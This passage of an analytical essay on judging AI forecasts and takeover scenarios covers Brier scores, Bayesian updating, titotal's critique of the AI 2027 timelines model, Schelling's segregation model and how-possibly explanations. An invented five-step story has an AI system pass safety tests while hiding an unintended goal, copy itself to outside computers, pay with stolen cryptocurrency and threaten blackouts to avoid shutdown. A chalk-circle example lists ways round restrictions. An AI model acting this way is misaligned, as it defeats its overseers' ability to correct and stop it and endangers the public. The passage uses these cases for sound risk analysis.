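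Another reader of the evaluation keeps a running scorecard of Aschenbrenner's essay. At the two-year mark, three predictions were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. The predictions about spending on AI did best. The wrong one was that freely downloadable models would fade while American companies kept their methods secret. Instead, downloadable Chinese models were three to six months behind the leaders. The grader did not accept as a defense that the very best models are still proprietary, because the essay's case for guarding AI secrets depends on the broader claim that downloadable models would fade. The grader also stated publicly in advance that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row would change the verdict.

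### Scoring probabilities

The *AI 2027* team's performance in 2025 is easier to judge when compared with other people's. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress about a year ahead. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, so the respondents don't represent the general public.

Their median forecasts for benchmarks were good. They predicted 40 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the result was 40.7. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, as was the one in *AI 2027*. They predicted 88 percent, and the result at the end of the year was 80.9. Their forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was too low, at 62 percent when the best system scored 82. Their biggest miss was the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they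 put at $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion. *AI 2027* was much more accurate on revenue, but it was published a few months later and drew on newer figures.

The survey also included yes-or-no questions, which allow a stricter kind of scoring. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts that people now use for all kinds of predictions. If a forecaster gives event *i* a probability pᵢ, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then over N events

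Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] / N.

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything always gets 0.25.

Three of the questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own official risk rating for its models in a given area. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The score is therefore

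(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. Nearly two-thirds of the penalty comes from the weapons question. Three related questions about one company are far too few to judge anybody by, but they show how the score works.

Forecasters minimize their expected Brier score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but announces p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the penalty is smallest when p equals q.

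A story without probabilities can't be given a Brier score, because the formula needs a probability. Suppose the superhuman coders in *AI 2027* haven't appeared by the end of March 2027. If a critic reads the story as predicting them with a probability of 1, the penalty is 1. But Scott Alexander's "80th percentile" label suggests a probability nearer 20 percent, which makes the penalty 0.04. The penalty varies by a factor of 25 depending on a number that isn't in the story, so an author who supplies that number afterwards can choose almost any score.

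The team's separate probability forecasts do not have this problem. If METR's November estimate is right, the August model's figure of less than 4 percent gets a penalty of at least 0.96², or 0.92. One such result doesn't prove the model bad, since events with a 4 percent chance should happen one time in 25. Testing whether the probabilities were any good would take many such forecasts, and a scenario writer who wants a record that can be tested this way has to publish a probability beside each dated claim.

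### How much a correct prediction supports the mechanism

Even an excellent score leaves open whether the scenario's explanation is right. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a correct prediction should change a reader's mind. For a mechanism M, a rival account R and an event E,

P(M given E) / P(R given E) = [P(M) / P(R)] × [P(E given M) / P(E given R)].

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is how much more strongly one account led people to expect the event than the other did.

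Let M be the mechanism in *AI 2027*, in which automated research makes AI progress much faster, and R the view that AI will keep improving steadily without such a burst. Suppose, for simplicity, that one of the two is true and that a reader initially gives M a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. OpenAI's revenue then reaches $20 billion. If this was 90 percent likely under M and 80 percent likely under R, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, and the reader's probability for M should rise to only about 22 percent. The increase is small because someone who expected steady progress would also have expected revenue to grow.

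Ten hits like this would raise the probability to 45 percent if they were independent, but they aren't. Revenue, data centres and better coding agents tend to come together, because each helps to pay for or improve the others. The hits after the first few therefore add little evidence.

An event might be 30 percent likely under M but only 3 percent likely under R. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the reader's probability for M should rise from 20 percent to 71 percent. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.7/0.97, and the probability falls to about 15 percent. So a prediction on which the two accounts disagree is a better test of them than a page of predictions on which they agree, even when the author thinks that prediction will probably fail.

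The 2025 survey supports the point that the accuracy of short-term benchmark forecasts doesn't separate the rival views very well. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive forecasts than people who expected them later, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. The good benchmark forecasts of 2025 are therefore not proof of short timelines.

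How much AI speeds up AI research is the most useful thing to watch in *AI 2027*, because that is where the scenario departs from steady progress. It was also the weakest result in the February grading. If METR's recent estimate holds up, it should change readers' views more than all the revenue figures combined. However, METR's range for the overall acceleration at Anthropic was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and a value near the bottom would be much easier to reconcile with R.

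### titotal's critique of the timelines model

People can also examine the reasoning behind a date before the date arrives. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes on forums as titotal criticized in detail the model that supported the scenario's date for superhuman coders. The AI Futures Project answered at length in its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

The simpler version of the model extends METR's time horizons into the future until they are long enough for a superhuman coder. The authors gave about 45 percent weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

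4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. This date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so an AI system that could manage only tasks lasting a few nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks. titotal thought this absurd and found little in the original write-up to justify the curve.

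The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of doubling depends on how capable the system already is. They also defended the infinite horizon, arguing that the horizon is measured in human working time and has no limit for a system that is better than people at coding tasks of every length. They admitted that their thinking had been underdeveloped when they published, but concluded that the curve deserved more weight than they had given it.

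This defence supports some kind of faster-than-exponential growth at some point, but it does not establish when the growth speeds up or that 10 percent is the right figure. The authors say they are still highly uncertain about the shape of the growth. titotal drew six curves through roughly the same data, with superhuman coders arriving in under a year on one, in about ten years on another and never on a third. The authors agreed that such different curves can be drawn.

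titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it gave implausible values for the past. This exposed a bug. The authors assumed that AI multiplied the speed of AI research by 1.1 at the start and would multiply it by 8.5 once superhuman coders arrived. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5, and then add the 1 back, giving 1.87. Fixing this alone moved the median arrival date nine months later. Together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the team, the median with Lifland's settings went from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30. The team paid each critic $500.

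titotal objects to people basing life decisions on a model this uncertain and prefers plans that work under almost any timeline. The authors answer that some guess about timing is unavoidable. A student who chooses to spend years at law school is betting that AI will not make the degree worthless, even without putting a number on it. And if plans should work under any timeline, they should also work under a short one. This is a good argument for taking 2027 seriously as a possibility, though a 30 percent chance would justify that as well as a 55 percent chance. It is a weaker argument for trusting the model's specific dates, which a single line of code moved by nine months.

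The corrections may turn out to have made the model's forecast less accurate. In August 2026 Lifland was glad to have kept a personal median of 2030 when an earlier version of the model gave December 2028. By November Lifland, too, expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027. If superhuman coders arrive that year, the faulty version of the model, with its median of August 2027, will have come closer than the corrected one. But the faulty version still contained the bug, and its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the halfway point was still more than 60 percent higher than its author intended.

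## Finding the mechanism: what false models can explain

Checking a scenario's dates reveals little about its mechanism, which needs a separate test. That test is awkward to design because the writer invented most of the story in which the mechanism appears. Economists have a similar problem with their models. *Models and Explanation* (Bokulich, 2017) surveys how philosophers have dealt with it and quotes a paradox from one of them, Julian Reiss: economic models are false, they explain things, and only true accounts explain. Many people hold all three beliefs, but the three can't all be true.

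Some philosophers answer that only the true parts of a model explain, and that the false parts don't interfere. Others think a model sometimes explains partly because of its idealizations, the falsehoods or simplifications its makers deliberately include so they can see or work out something else. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a good example for judging these answers, because anyone can run it with a handful of coins, and researchers have spent more than fifty years changing its rules and comparing it with real cities.

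### Schelling's checkerboard

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, wanted to find out how much segregation individual choices could produce without organised discrimination or differences in income. He took a board with 13 rows and 16 columns, scattered 138 pieces of two kinds across it at random, and left the other 70 squares empty. The pieces stand for households from two groups. He then applied one rule to all of them:

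1. Look at a piece's neighbours, meaning the pieces on the eight squares around it.
2. If at least half of them are of the same kind as the piece, leave it where it is.
3. Otherwise, move it to the nearest empty square where at least half of its neighbours would be of its own kind.
4. Repeat until no piece needs to move.

At the start, an average of about half of each piece's neighbours were of its own kind, and 43 pieces had too few neighbours of their own kind. By the end, the average had risen to between four-fifths and five-sixths, and the number of pieces with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54. When Schelling moved the pieces in a different order, he got a different map that was even more segregated.

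The rule doesn't require clusters, since alternating diagonal lines of the two kinds would give every piece enough neighbours of its own kind. But in mixed areas, each move can set off others. When a piece leaves, its old neighbours of the same kind lose a like neighbour, and some of them are left with fewer than half their neighbours of their own kind. When it arrives somewhere else, any neighbours of the other kind gain an unlike neighbour, and some of those drop below half too. The moves stop only when most pieces are in clusters.

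The share of like neighbours that each piece needs strongly affects the outcome. When pieces needed only about a third of their neighbours to be like them, less than 60 percent of neighbours ended up alike. When they needed half, the figure was 80 percent or more.

### What the checkerboard explains about real cities

Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, separates three claims that someone makes in offering this model as an explanation: the pattern occurs, the supposed causes are present, and those causes produce the pattern. The board is relevant only to the third claim, and it shows only that the causes produce the pattern on a board.

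The first claim is plainly true, since American cities are segregated. Survey evidence supports the second. *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model* (Clark and Fossett, 2008) reports a study in Los Angeles that asked people to fill in an imaginary neighbourhood around their own home. Between 60 percent (of Black respondents) and 75 percent (of Asian respondents) put their own group in at least three of the eight nearest houses, and few people in any group wanted only their own. These are roughly the mild preferences Schelling assumed. But some of them may come from fear of hostile neighbours, in which case the model has not really left discrimination out.

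The third claim is the hardest to establish. Schelling did not try to determine how much of real segregation comes from individual choice, and did not claim that choice was more powerful than organised discrimination or sorting by income. Clark and Fossett add that nobody has separated the effects of preferences from those of discrimination in real cities. The online notebook entry *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in America.

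The best evidence on this point comes from *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change* (Davis, Easton and Thies, 2025), which tested the checkerboard against another of Schelling's models, in which people care only about the mix inside their own fixed neighbourhood. In the checkerboard, people also care about who lives across the boundary, so large clusters should form and change mainly at their edges. Census data for more than 100 American metropolitan areas from 1970 to 2000 fitted the checkerboard much better. In the 1970s, a steep fall in the white population was more than six times as likely in urban areas near a minority cluster as in the suburbs.

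This supports one part of the model, that people respond to who lives nearby. It does not show that their preferences were mild, because strong prejudice would also produce clusters that change at the edges. Davis and colleagues list government intervention and collective action among the causes of segregation.

According to *Urban and Scientific Segregation* (2007), the original model can explain a few houses of one group surrounded by another but not a district the size of Harlem. *Schelling's Segregation Model* (2007) likewise concludes that the striking pattern on Schelling's board appears only in small cities. In a large city, the average household may still have mostly similar neighbours, but the clusters cover a much smaller part of the city.

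In the model, preferences much milder than a desire for segregation can still produce clusters. So we can't tell from a segregated map alone whether the people on it wanted segregation or had milder preferences.

### What a false model has to get right

One way to defend a simplified model is to put the missing detail back and see whether the result still holds. The philosopher Ernan McMullin called this de-idealization. Bokulich cites McMullin's example of Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which explained why the coastlines of distant continents fit together but not what moved the continents. Plate tectonics later replaced the theory but kept its central idea. McMullin added that the corrections must have a theoretical justification, since anyone can make a bad model fit by adjusting it after the fact. Clark and Fossett did something similar for the checkerboard model, giving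 simulated households incomes and a desire for good housing as well as ethnic preferences. They report that such simulations still produce patterns like those in real cities.

Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober propose a narrower test, under which an idealization is harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted result. For example, biologists can explain the height from which crows drop walnuts by working out which height best balances the chance of cracking the shell against the effort of flying higher. Such models often assume an infinitely large population, which is impossible, but this hardly matters if the birds behave much as the model predicts.

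It isn't always obvious which idealizations are harmless. The rule a piece uses to find a new square can decide the outcome of the checkerboard model, even though it looks like a minor detail. In *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2025) ran 54 versions of the model, mostly varying this rule. When pieces searched the whole board at random, segregation began once they required about 35 percent of their neighbours to be like them. When they tried the nearest squares first, it began at about 45 percent. Ten versions never segregated. In many of those, the pieces searched only nearby and either took the first empty square without checking it or gave up after a limited number of tries.

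Carl Craver and David Kaplan set a stricter standard. They think a model explains only if its parts correspond to the parts of the real mechanism and interact in the same way. Craver therefore denied that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations explained how nerve cells fire, even though they correctly gave many of the cells' electrical properties. By this standard the checkerboard is incomplete at best, as it has no banks, landlords or estate agents. Kaplan also thinks that a model explains better the more accurate and detailed it is. That would be bad advice for scenario writers, who can add detail without limit and can't check most of it. But Craver and Kaplan are right to ask for matching parts. If a story depends on an AI system "getting around" a company's security, a reader should ask what the security consists of and which part of it fails.

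Bokulich's own account is less strict about parts. A model explains something if it meets two conditions. It must correctly capture what depends on what, so that people can use it to work out what would have happened if things had been different. People must also have a justification for trusting the model in the case at hand. For example, light rays do not exist according to modern physics, which treats light as waves. A ray diagram still correctly shows how a building's shadow would change if the building were taller. The wave theory justifies using the diagram, because it explains why rays work for buildings and fail for very narrow slits.

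This seems the most useful of these accounts for judging scenarios, because it allows invented companies and machines but still sets a demanding standard for scenarios that use them. We can use the checkerboard to answer some what-if questions, such as what happens if people demand a third instead of half. The findings about city size show where those answers stop applying. Scenario writers rarely state such a limit for their own scenarios.

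### Explaining by showing that details don't matter

*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) argues that some models explain without closely resembling their subject. Its main example is a model of flowing liquid in which point particles move in six possible directions on a hexagonal grid and turn by 60 degrees when they collide in certain ways. No real liquid is like this, but the average motion of many particles reproduces the way a liquid flows through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls.

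Batterman and Rice find the explanation in a mathematical procedure that shows why the differences are irrelevant. The procedure replaces small groups of neighbouring sites with their average, then repeats this on the averages, so that the details gradually disappear. Systems that reach the same end result form a "universality class" and behave alike on a large scale, whatever they are made of. In this case, the members share only a few general features, such as conserving quantities like momentum and having particles that affect only what is near them.

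Marc Lange raised three objections in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015). If the grid and the water simply belong to the same class, it is unclear why the grid should explain the water and not the other way round. Belonging to the class also looks like just another feature the two share, and Batterman and Rice wanted to replace explanations that rely on shared features. Lange also saw no reason why an explanation that relies on a shared feature must explain why so many things share it.

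McKenna defends Batterman and Rice in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*. McKenna reads them as trying to explain why many different liquids all flow in the same way. Neither the grid nor any one liquid explains that, so the question of which explains the other doesn't arise. McKenna answers the third objection by arguing that without an account of why the details are irrelevant, the resemblance between the grid and the water might be a coincidence.

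Lange has a point about single cases, since a symmetry can explain how a particular liquid flows even if nobody knows where the symmetry comes from. But McKenna is right that people need to know why the details don't matter before they rely on a caricature. Readers of an AI scenario are in that position, so anyone who argues that the details of a story don't matter should explain why.

### Changing one feature at a time

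Michael Strevens calls the features that matter "difference-makers". Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, summarises the test as removing a factor from a correct causal model and checking whether the outcome still follows. Schelling did much the same on his board. In one run, the rule required each piece to have three neighbours of its own kind, however many of the other kind it had. The board ended up about as segregated as before, so a wish to avoid the other group is not a difference-maker, as long as people want enough neighbours from their own.

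Readers can test which features of a scenario matter to its outcome. They first have to specify the outcome, because a feature may matter for one outcome and not for another. Then they list the features and change each in turn while holding the others fixed. It helps to change each feature in two ways, first by replacing it with something that would do the same job, and then by removing that job from the scenario.

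Here is an invented story in five steps, in which the outcome is that people can no longer shut an AI system down:

1. A company trains a system that ends up with a goal nobody intended.
2. The system behaves well in every safety test, so the company notices nothing.
3. A rival is three months behind, so the company hurries to let the system run its servers.
4. The system copies itself to rented computers in Iceland and pays with stolen cryptocurrency.
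5. When the company tries to shut it down, the copies threaten to black out three cities, and the government gives in.

| Step | Swap | Removal | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Unintended goal | A different unintended goal: same outcome, if being shut down would still get in the way | The system accepts being shut down: outcome fails | Difference-maker |
| 2. Missed warning | The tests find the problem but managers disbelieve them: same outcome | The company knows and stops: outcome fails | Difference-maker |
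| 3. Close rival | Investors demand an early launch: same outcome | Nobody hurries: unclear | Depends on whether more time for testing would help |
| 4. Icelandic computers | Hacked computers in Brazil: same outcome | No computers outside the company: outcome fails | Outside computers matter, Iceland does not |
| 5. Blackout threat | A threat to the banks: same outcome | The copies have no threat to make: unclear | Depends on whether anyone can find the copies |

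Without the cryptocurrency, the three cities and the three months, the story is much shorter. A system has a reason to resist being shut down, its makers don't know or don't act, and it gets hold of computers that they can't switch off. The two unclear entries may be the most valuable part of the table, because they are questions somebody could investigate.

The procedure has a blind spot where a story contains a backup. Suppose the copies can make a credible threat and are also so well hidden that nobody can find them all. Taking away the threat changes nothing, because the copies are still hidden. Revealing the copies also changes nothing, because they can still make the threat. A reader who changes one feature at a time will mark both as incidental, although taking away both would prevent the outcome. In symbols, the outcome has the form

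A and (B or C),

and a test of B alone or C alone will miss their importance. The remedy is to change features in pairs. Five features make only 10 pairs, and even the full set of combinations comes to 2⁵, or 32. With twenty features there are more than a million combinations, which is a good reason to shorten the list first.

Rice raises a more basic objection, that some falsehoods can't be isolated and corrected one by one. Physicists explain boiling and freezing with models that contain infinitely many particles. If they put in the true, finite number, the sharp change from liquid to gas disappears from the mathematics, though real liquids still boil. By the test above, having infinitely many particles would count as a difference-maker, even though no real liquid has infinitely many.

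Someone using the test can therefore mistake something only the model requires for something required in the world. Something similar could happen with the five-step story, which treats the system at every step as a single agent with one lasting plan. If the system were really thousands of copies with short-lived and conflicting aims, the reader would have to fill in the whole table again rather than correct one line.

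A larger difference from Schelling's board is that nobody can run the story. The rules determine where Schelling's pieces go, but an entry of "outcome fails" in the table is somebody's opinion. Each entry is a conditional claim that needs evidence, perhaps from experiments on safety tests or from people who know how hard it is to trace a rented computer. If two people fill in the table differently, they can at least see where they disagree.

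### Many routes to one end

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that most details of their story don't matter. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that Sable's route is one of many, almost all of which lead to the same end. They sketch three other ways the story could begin. A breakthrough in memory or learning might produce a much more general kind of AI. Progress might stall for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. Or AI systems might spread gradually through the economy without a breakthrough, while people patch each problem as it comes up, until "on some Tuesday" the systems are strong enough to push people aside by acting together.

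Batterman and Rice discuss claims of this kind, and this one needs the support they demand. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing than one, but adding stories doesn't test the conditions they all share. Their three openings vary how AI becomes powerful, but in all three the systems end up with aims that people did not intend and enough power to act on them. Similarly, trying many starting positions in Schelling's model doesn't test the effect of changing how many like neighbours a piece needs.

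Yudkowsky and Soares invite sceptics to write a detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories make the AI either unrealistically easy to align with the intended goals or unrealistically weak. The exercise points to the two features they think make the difference, but it can't settle whether such an AI is unrealistic, which is what their critics dispute. They accept that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of their book, not on the story.

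MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) supplies part of such an argument. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The essay argues that an AI system able to do science and engineering could overtake humans quickly in many different ways, and that any one of its possible advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. If there were five such advantages, each with an independent 40 percent chance of being real and sufficient, the chance of at least one would be

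1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92 percent.

This kind of argument is strong because a critic has to rebut each advantage separately, unless the advantages share a weakness. If all five required a kind of experiment that AI systems can't speed up, for instance, one objection would answer them all. The argument supports only one step, that AI could overtake people quickly, and not the claim that such a system would have harmful goals.

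The gradual opening is the hardest case for the claim that details are irrelevant, because it gives people years to study and correct AI systems, whereas Sable's makers had almost no time. Anyone who claims that the two stories must end the same way has to argue that the extra years wouldn't help much, perhaps because the patches hide the problem without fixing it. That may be true, but it is the same question left open in the third row of the table, and we can't answer it by counting routes.

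Even if every route led to the same catastrophe, planners would still need to know which one they were on, because that could greatly change their plan. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure against one danger can make another worse. For example, restricting the most advanced AI to governments and a few trusted companies might keep it from people who would misuse it, but it would also concentrate power.

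### Choosing a scenario because it is easy to analyse

Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose the setting of their story because it was "plausible and easy to write". The economist Robin Hanson defends a similar choice in *Rah Simple Scenarios*. Planners often describe possible futures as variations on a baseline, and Hanson often prefers a simpler baseline to the obvious one, the most likely future. Even if a major war is likely in the next hundred years, it may be better to start from a future without one, because that makes it easier to work out what a war between India and Pakistan, or between China and Taiwan, would change.

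Hanson recommends simplicity only up to a point. A future in which an asteroid kills everything is very simple but nearly useless. Some features belong in the baseline because the forecast is about them, and others because the alternatives are so unlikely. He compares the method to looking for lost keys under a lamppost. The keys probably aren't there, but it's a good place from which to plan a search of the dark.

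One commenter accepted that every science idealizes, but objected that scenario planners reason from a list of alternatives that may leave out what actually happens. Another worried that a handful of tidy scenarios will probably miss rare but enormous events.

Hanson's main point holds despite these objections. An unlikely baseline can still be a good tool for finding difference-makers, just as the checkerboard is. But the objections do count against any conclusion that begins "in every scenario we considered", and so against the claim that almost all paths to the future lead to ruin.

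A simple baseline can also mislead because a feature can matter in one setting and not in another. In a peaceful world, removing the rival from the five-step story might give the company a year for tests. In a world at war, the government might demand the system at once, and removing the rival would change nothing. A planner who tried only the peaceful baseline would overrate the rival's importance. Repeating the exercise with a second, very different baseline is an easy way to catch this mistake.

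### Explaining something that has not happened

AI takeover scenarios differ from Schelling's model in one important way, which is that they have no known pattern to explain. People could see segregated cities before Schelling built his model, and Davis and colleagues could later use the details of that segregation to choose between two models. For an AI takeover, the first of Sugden's three claims, that the thing occurs, is missing, so the third can only be that the causes *would* produce it.

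For now, the mechanism in a takeover story can give at most a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could happen without the claim that it will. Researchers can still look for its causes long before any catastrophe by checking whether training produces goals that nobody intended and whether safety tests miss them. But they will mostly be checking systems that are weaker than the one in the story and can still be switched off. Schelling's clusters looked like whole districts on a board of 208 squares but turned out to be small patches in a large city. A laboratory result alone doesn't show whether a mechanism would shrink in the same way or grow when the scale changes.

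## Testing what a scenario shows to be possible

The "could" in a how-possibly explanation has two meanings, which people often confuse when they argue about scenarios. *How-Possibly Explanations in Economics* (Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien, 2020) divides these explanations into epistemic and objective ones. An event is epistemically possible for someone if nothing that person knows rules it out. It is objectively possible if the world could produce it, regardless of what anyone knows.

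The distinction matters in economics because, as Çevik (2025) reports, most philosophers who think economic models explain anything think they explain how things could happen. A bank failure is a good example. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which customers wrongly believe a bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and so make it fail.

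Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It has $10 million in cash and $95 million in loans that the borrowers will eventually repay in full, so it is worth $5 million more than it owes. But if it has to sell the loans in a day, buyers will pay only 70 cents on the dollar. The most it can raise is

10 + 0.7 × 95 = $76.5 million.

If all the depositors ask for their money on the same day, the bank fails, although it never made a bad loan.

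Suppose the bank has failed and an investigator knows only that its loans were good. For the investigator, a run by depositors is epistemically possible. If the records then show that hardly anyone withdrew money that week, it no longer is. But a run remains objectively possible, because the arithmetic hasn't changed and a run could still have broken this bank. A run can also be epistemically possible without being objectively possible. If the central bank had secretly promised to lend the bank any amount it needed, a run could not have broken it, but an investigator who hadn't heard of the promise could not rule one out.

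The two claims need different evidence. An investigator supports the epistemic claim by checking the story against what is already known. This is easier the less the investigator knows, because someone who knows nothing about banking can rule out almost nothing. The objective claim needs evidence about the bank itself, such as proof that depositors can withdraw on demand and that nobody would lend to it in a crisis. Similarly, the claim that "for all we know, an AI system could hide its goals from every safety test" gets easier to defend the less we know about AI systems, but an experiment is needed to show that AI systems can hide their goals from these tests.

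### Refuting the claim that something can't happen

The bank story refutes the claim that only banks with bad loans can fail. However rare such runs are, one possible case of a bank failing without bad loans is enough to disprove it. Refuting claims that X can't happen without Y is the most defensible use of a how-possibly explanation.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues, against a common assumption, that enough disruption by AI could make humans lose control even if no AI system took it. The paper considers control over the things people ultimately care about, such as a reliable food supply, as well as control over the AI itself. As an invented example, suppose that AI systems handle most of a country's food orders, deliveries and payments. After a faulty update, they start to corrupt one another's records, and for months nobody can restore them. No system sought power or gained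 any, but people can no longer feed the cities. If this is possible, proving that AI systems don't seek power would not be enough to show that people will stay in control.

How much such a story has to show depends on the claim it is meant to refute. Epistemic possibility is enough to refute "we know this won't happen". Refuting "this can't happen" requires objective possibility, which here would mean evidence that shops and farmers couldn't fall back on telephones and paper. Neither kind of possibility refutes "this is unlikely". *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists 143 causal arguments from debates about existential risk from AI. One is that people will build advanced AI through a gradual process with human guidance, so a sudden takeover is unlikely. A vivid story of a sudden takeover does not answer this argument, because a sceptic who calls a takeover unlikely already accepts that it might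 happen.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) present a set of extinction scenarios to answer the question "but how?", which they say comes up constantly in policy debates. They sort the scenarios by whether anyone intended to kill, and if so, whether it was a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself. The sorting is useful even to someone who finds each scenario far-fetched, because it shows which scenarios an objection applies to. For example, the objection that no AI will ever want to kill people applies to only one of these groups.

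### What stops every coherent story from counting

In a paper subtitled "Anything Goes?", Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien call the assessment of how-possibly explanations an open question. The worry is that coherent stories are easy to write. A competent novelist could write one in which an AI system talks every head of state into resigning on the same afternoon, or one in which the first superhuman AI is so fond of people that nothing ever goes wrong. If coherence were enough, both stories would show something to be possible, but neither would deserve a minister's attention.

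Bokulich's requirement that people have a justification for trusting a model in the case at hand suggests a general answer, but it leaves open what would justify trusting a story about AI. Researchers have proposed quite different standards.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) starts with the example of a rocket that Alice is sure will land on the Moon. Bob replies that it is pointing at where the Moon is now and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves. Testing Bob's argument doesn't require a model that predicts the flight accurately, but the model must at least include the rocket's direction, its travel time and the Moon's motion. A model with a stationary Moon is useless for this purpose, however good it is in other ways.

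They apply the same method to a hypothesis they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the economist Charles Goodhart's rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The hypothesis is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They set out a typical argument for it and ask what a model would need in order to test each step, but take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

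| Step in the argument | What the model must contain | An example that falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can't specify their values perfectly, because ideas like "happiness" are hard to define in physical terms | The things people value must be made of something simpler | A game with two moves labelled "help" and "harm" |
| An imperfect goal gives an AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because almost anything can serve as a resource | The AI must be able to change or dismantle virtually everything | An online conference venue full of objects that do nothing |
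| Extreme disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and environment | Some outcome must stand for human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| Restrictions fail against a powerful enough AI, because the world offers ways round them | At least one such way round must exist | A model of the Earth built inside Minecraft |

The example for the last step is a powerful robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot might persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or use some trick that nobody foresaw. A model can test this step only if it allows at least one of these, so it needs other agents who respond flexibly, an AI that can copy itself, restrictions that are physically part of the model's world, or workings that the AI's designer doesn't know about.

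Kovarik and colleagues add two general requirements. The first is that the model's builders tried to make it reasonably accurate. The second, needed for a rigorous proof, is that an outstanding team of experts could work out the best strategies for each goal and show that they are the best, or nearly so. This is possible for some forms of poker but not for the real world.

Each requirement makes a model more complicated, so a model that meets all of them may be too complicated to analyse. The alternative, experimenting with increasingly powerful AI, could cause the disaster being studied. Kovarik and colleagues tentatively conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods". Their conclusion applies to testing the whole argument in one model, and they also suggest splitting the problem into smaller parts.

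Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, have since proved a result about one part. They consider an AI system that pursues a fixed objective and judges only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. Their proof compares two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that skilfully pursues a randomly chosen objective might rearrange the whole world into something nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues count a result as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between these two cases. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough system will produce catastrophes unless its objective carries an impractically large amount of information about what people want. If r* stands for people's true preferences and r̂ for the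 objective the system receives, then the designer's message must have a length of at least

k ≥ I(r*; r̂) bits,

where I is the amount of information that r̂ carries about r*.

This strong conditional claim makes the first step of the argument in the table much more precise. But the model treats outcomes as abstract points with values attached. It doesn't represent people, chalk circles or ways of crossing them, so it can't show whether restrictions on a real AI system would hold. Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

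### Matching each step to a demonstrated capability

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) object to arguments about loss of control that only show catastrophe to be "conceivable", including well-known ones by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They think such arguments give no guidance on what to do and may lead readers to conclude that they can safely wait for clearer evidence.

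In their own scenario, military AI agents plan and carry out cyberattacks without human help, and their makers then lose control of them. They take a standard model that divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's aim, and look for AI systems that have already carried out each stage. In 2025 they found examples for every stage except the last, in which the agent has to decide for itself how to pursue its aim in a messy network. They expected AI systems to become capable of this too, and thought it would be much easier to achieve than superintelligence.

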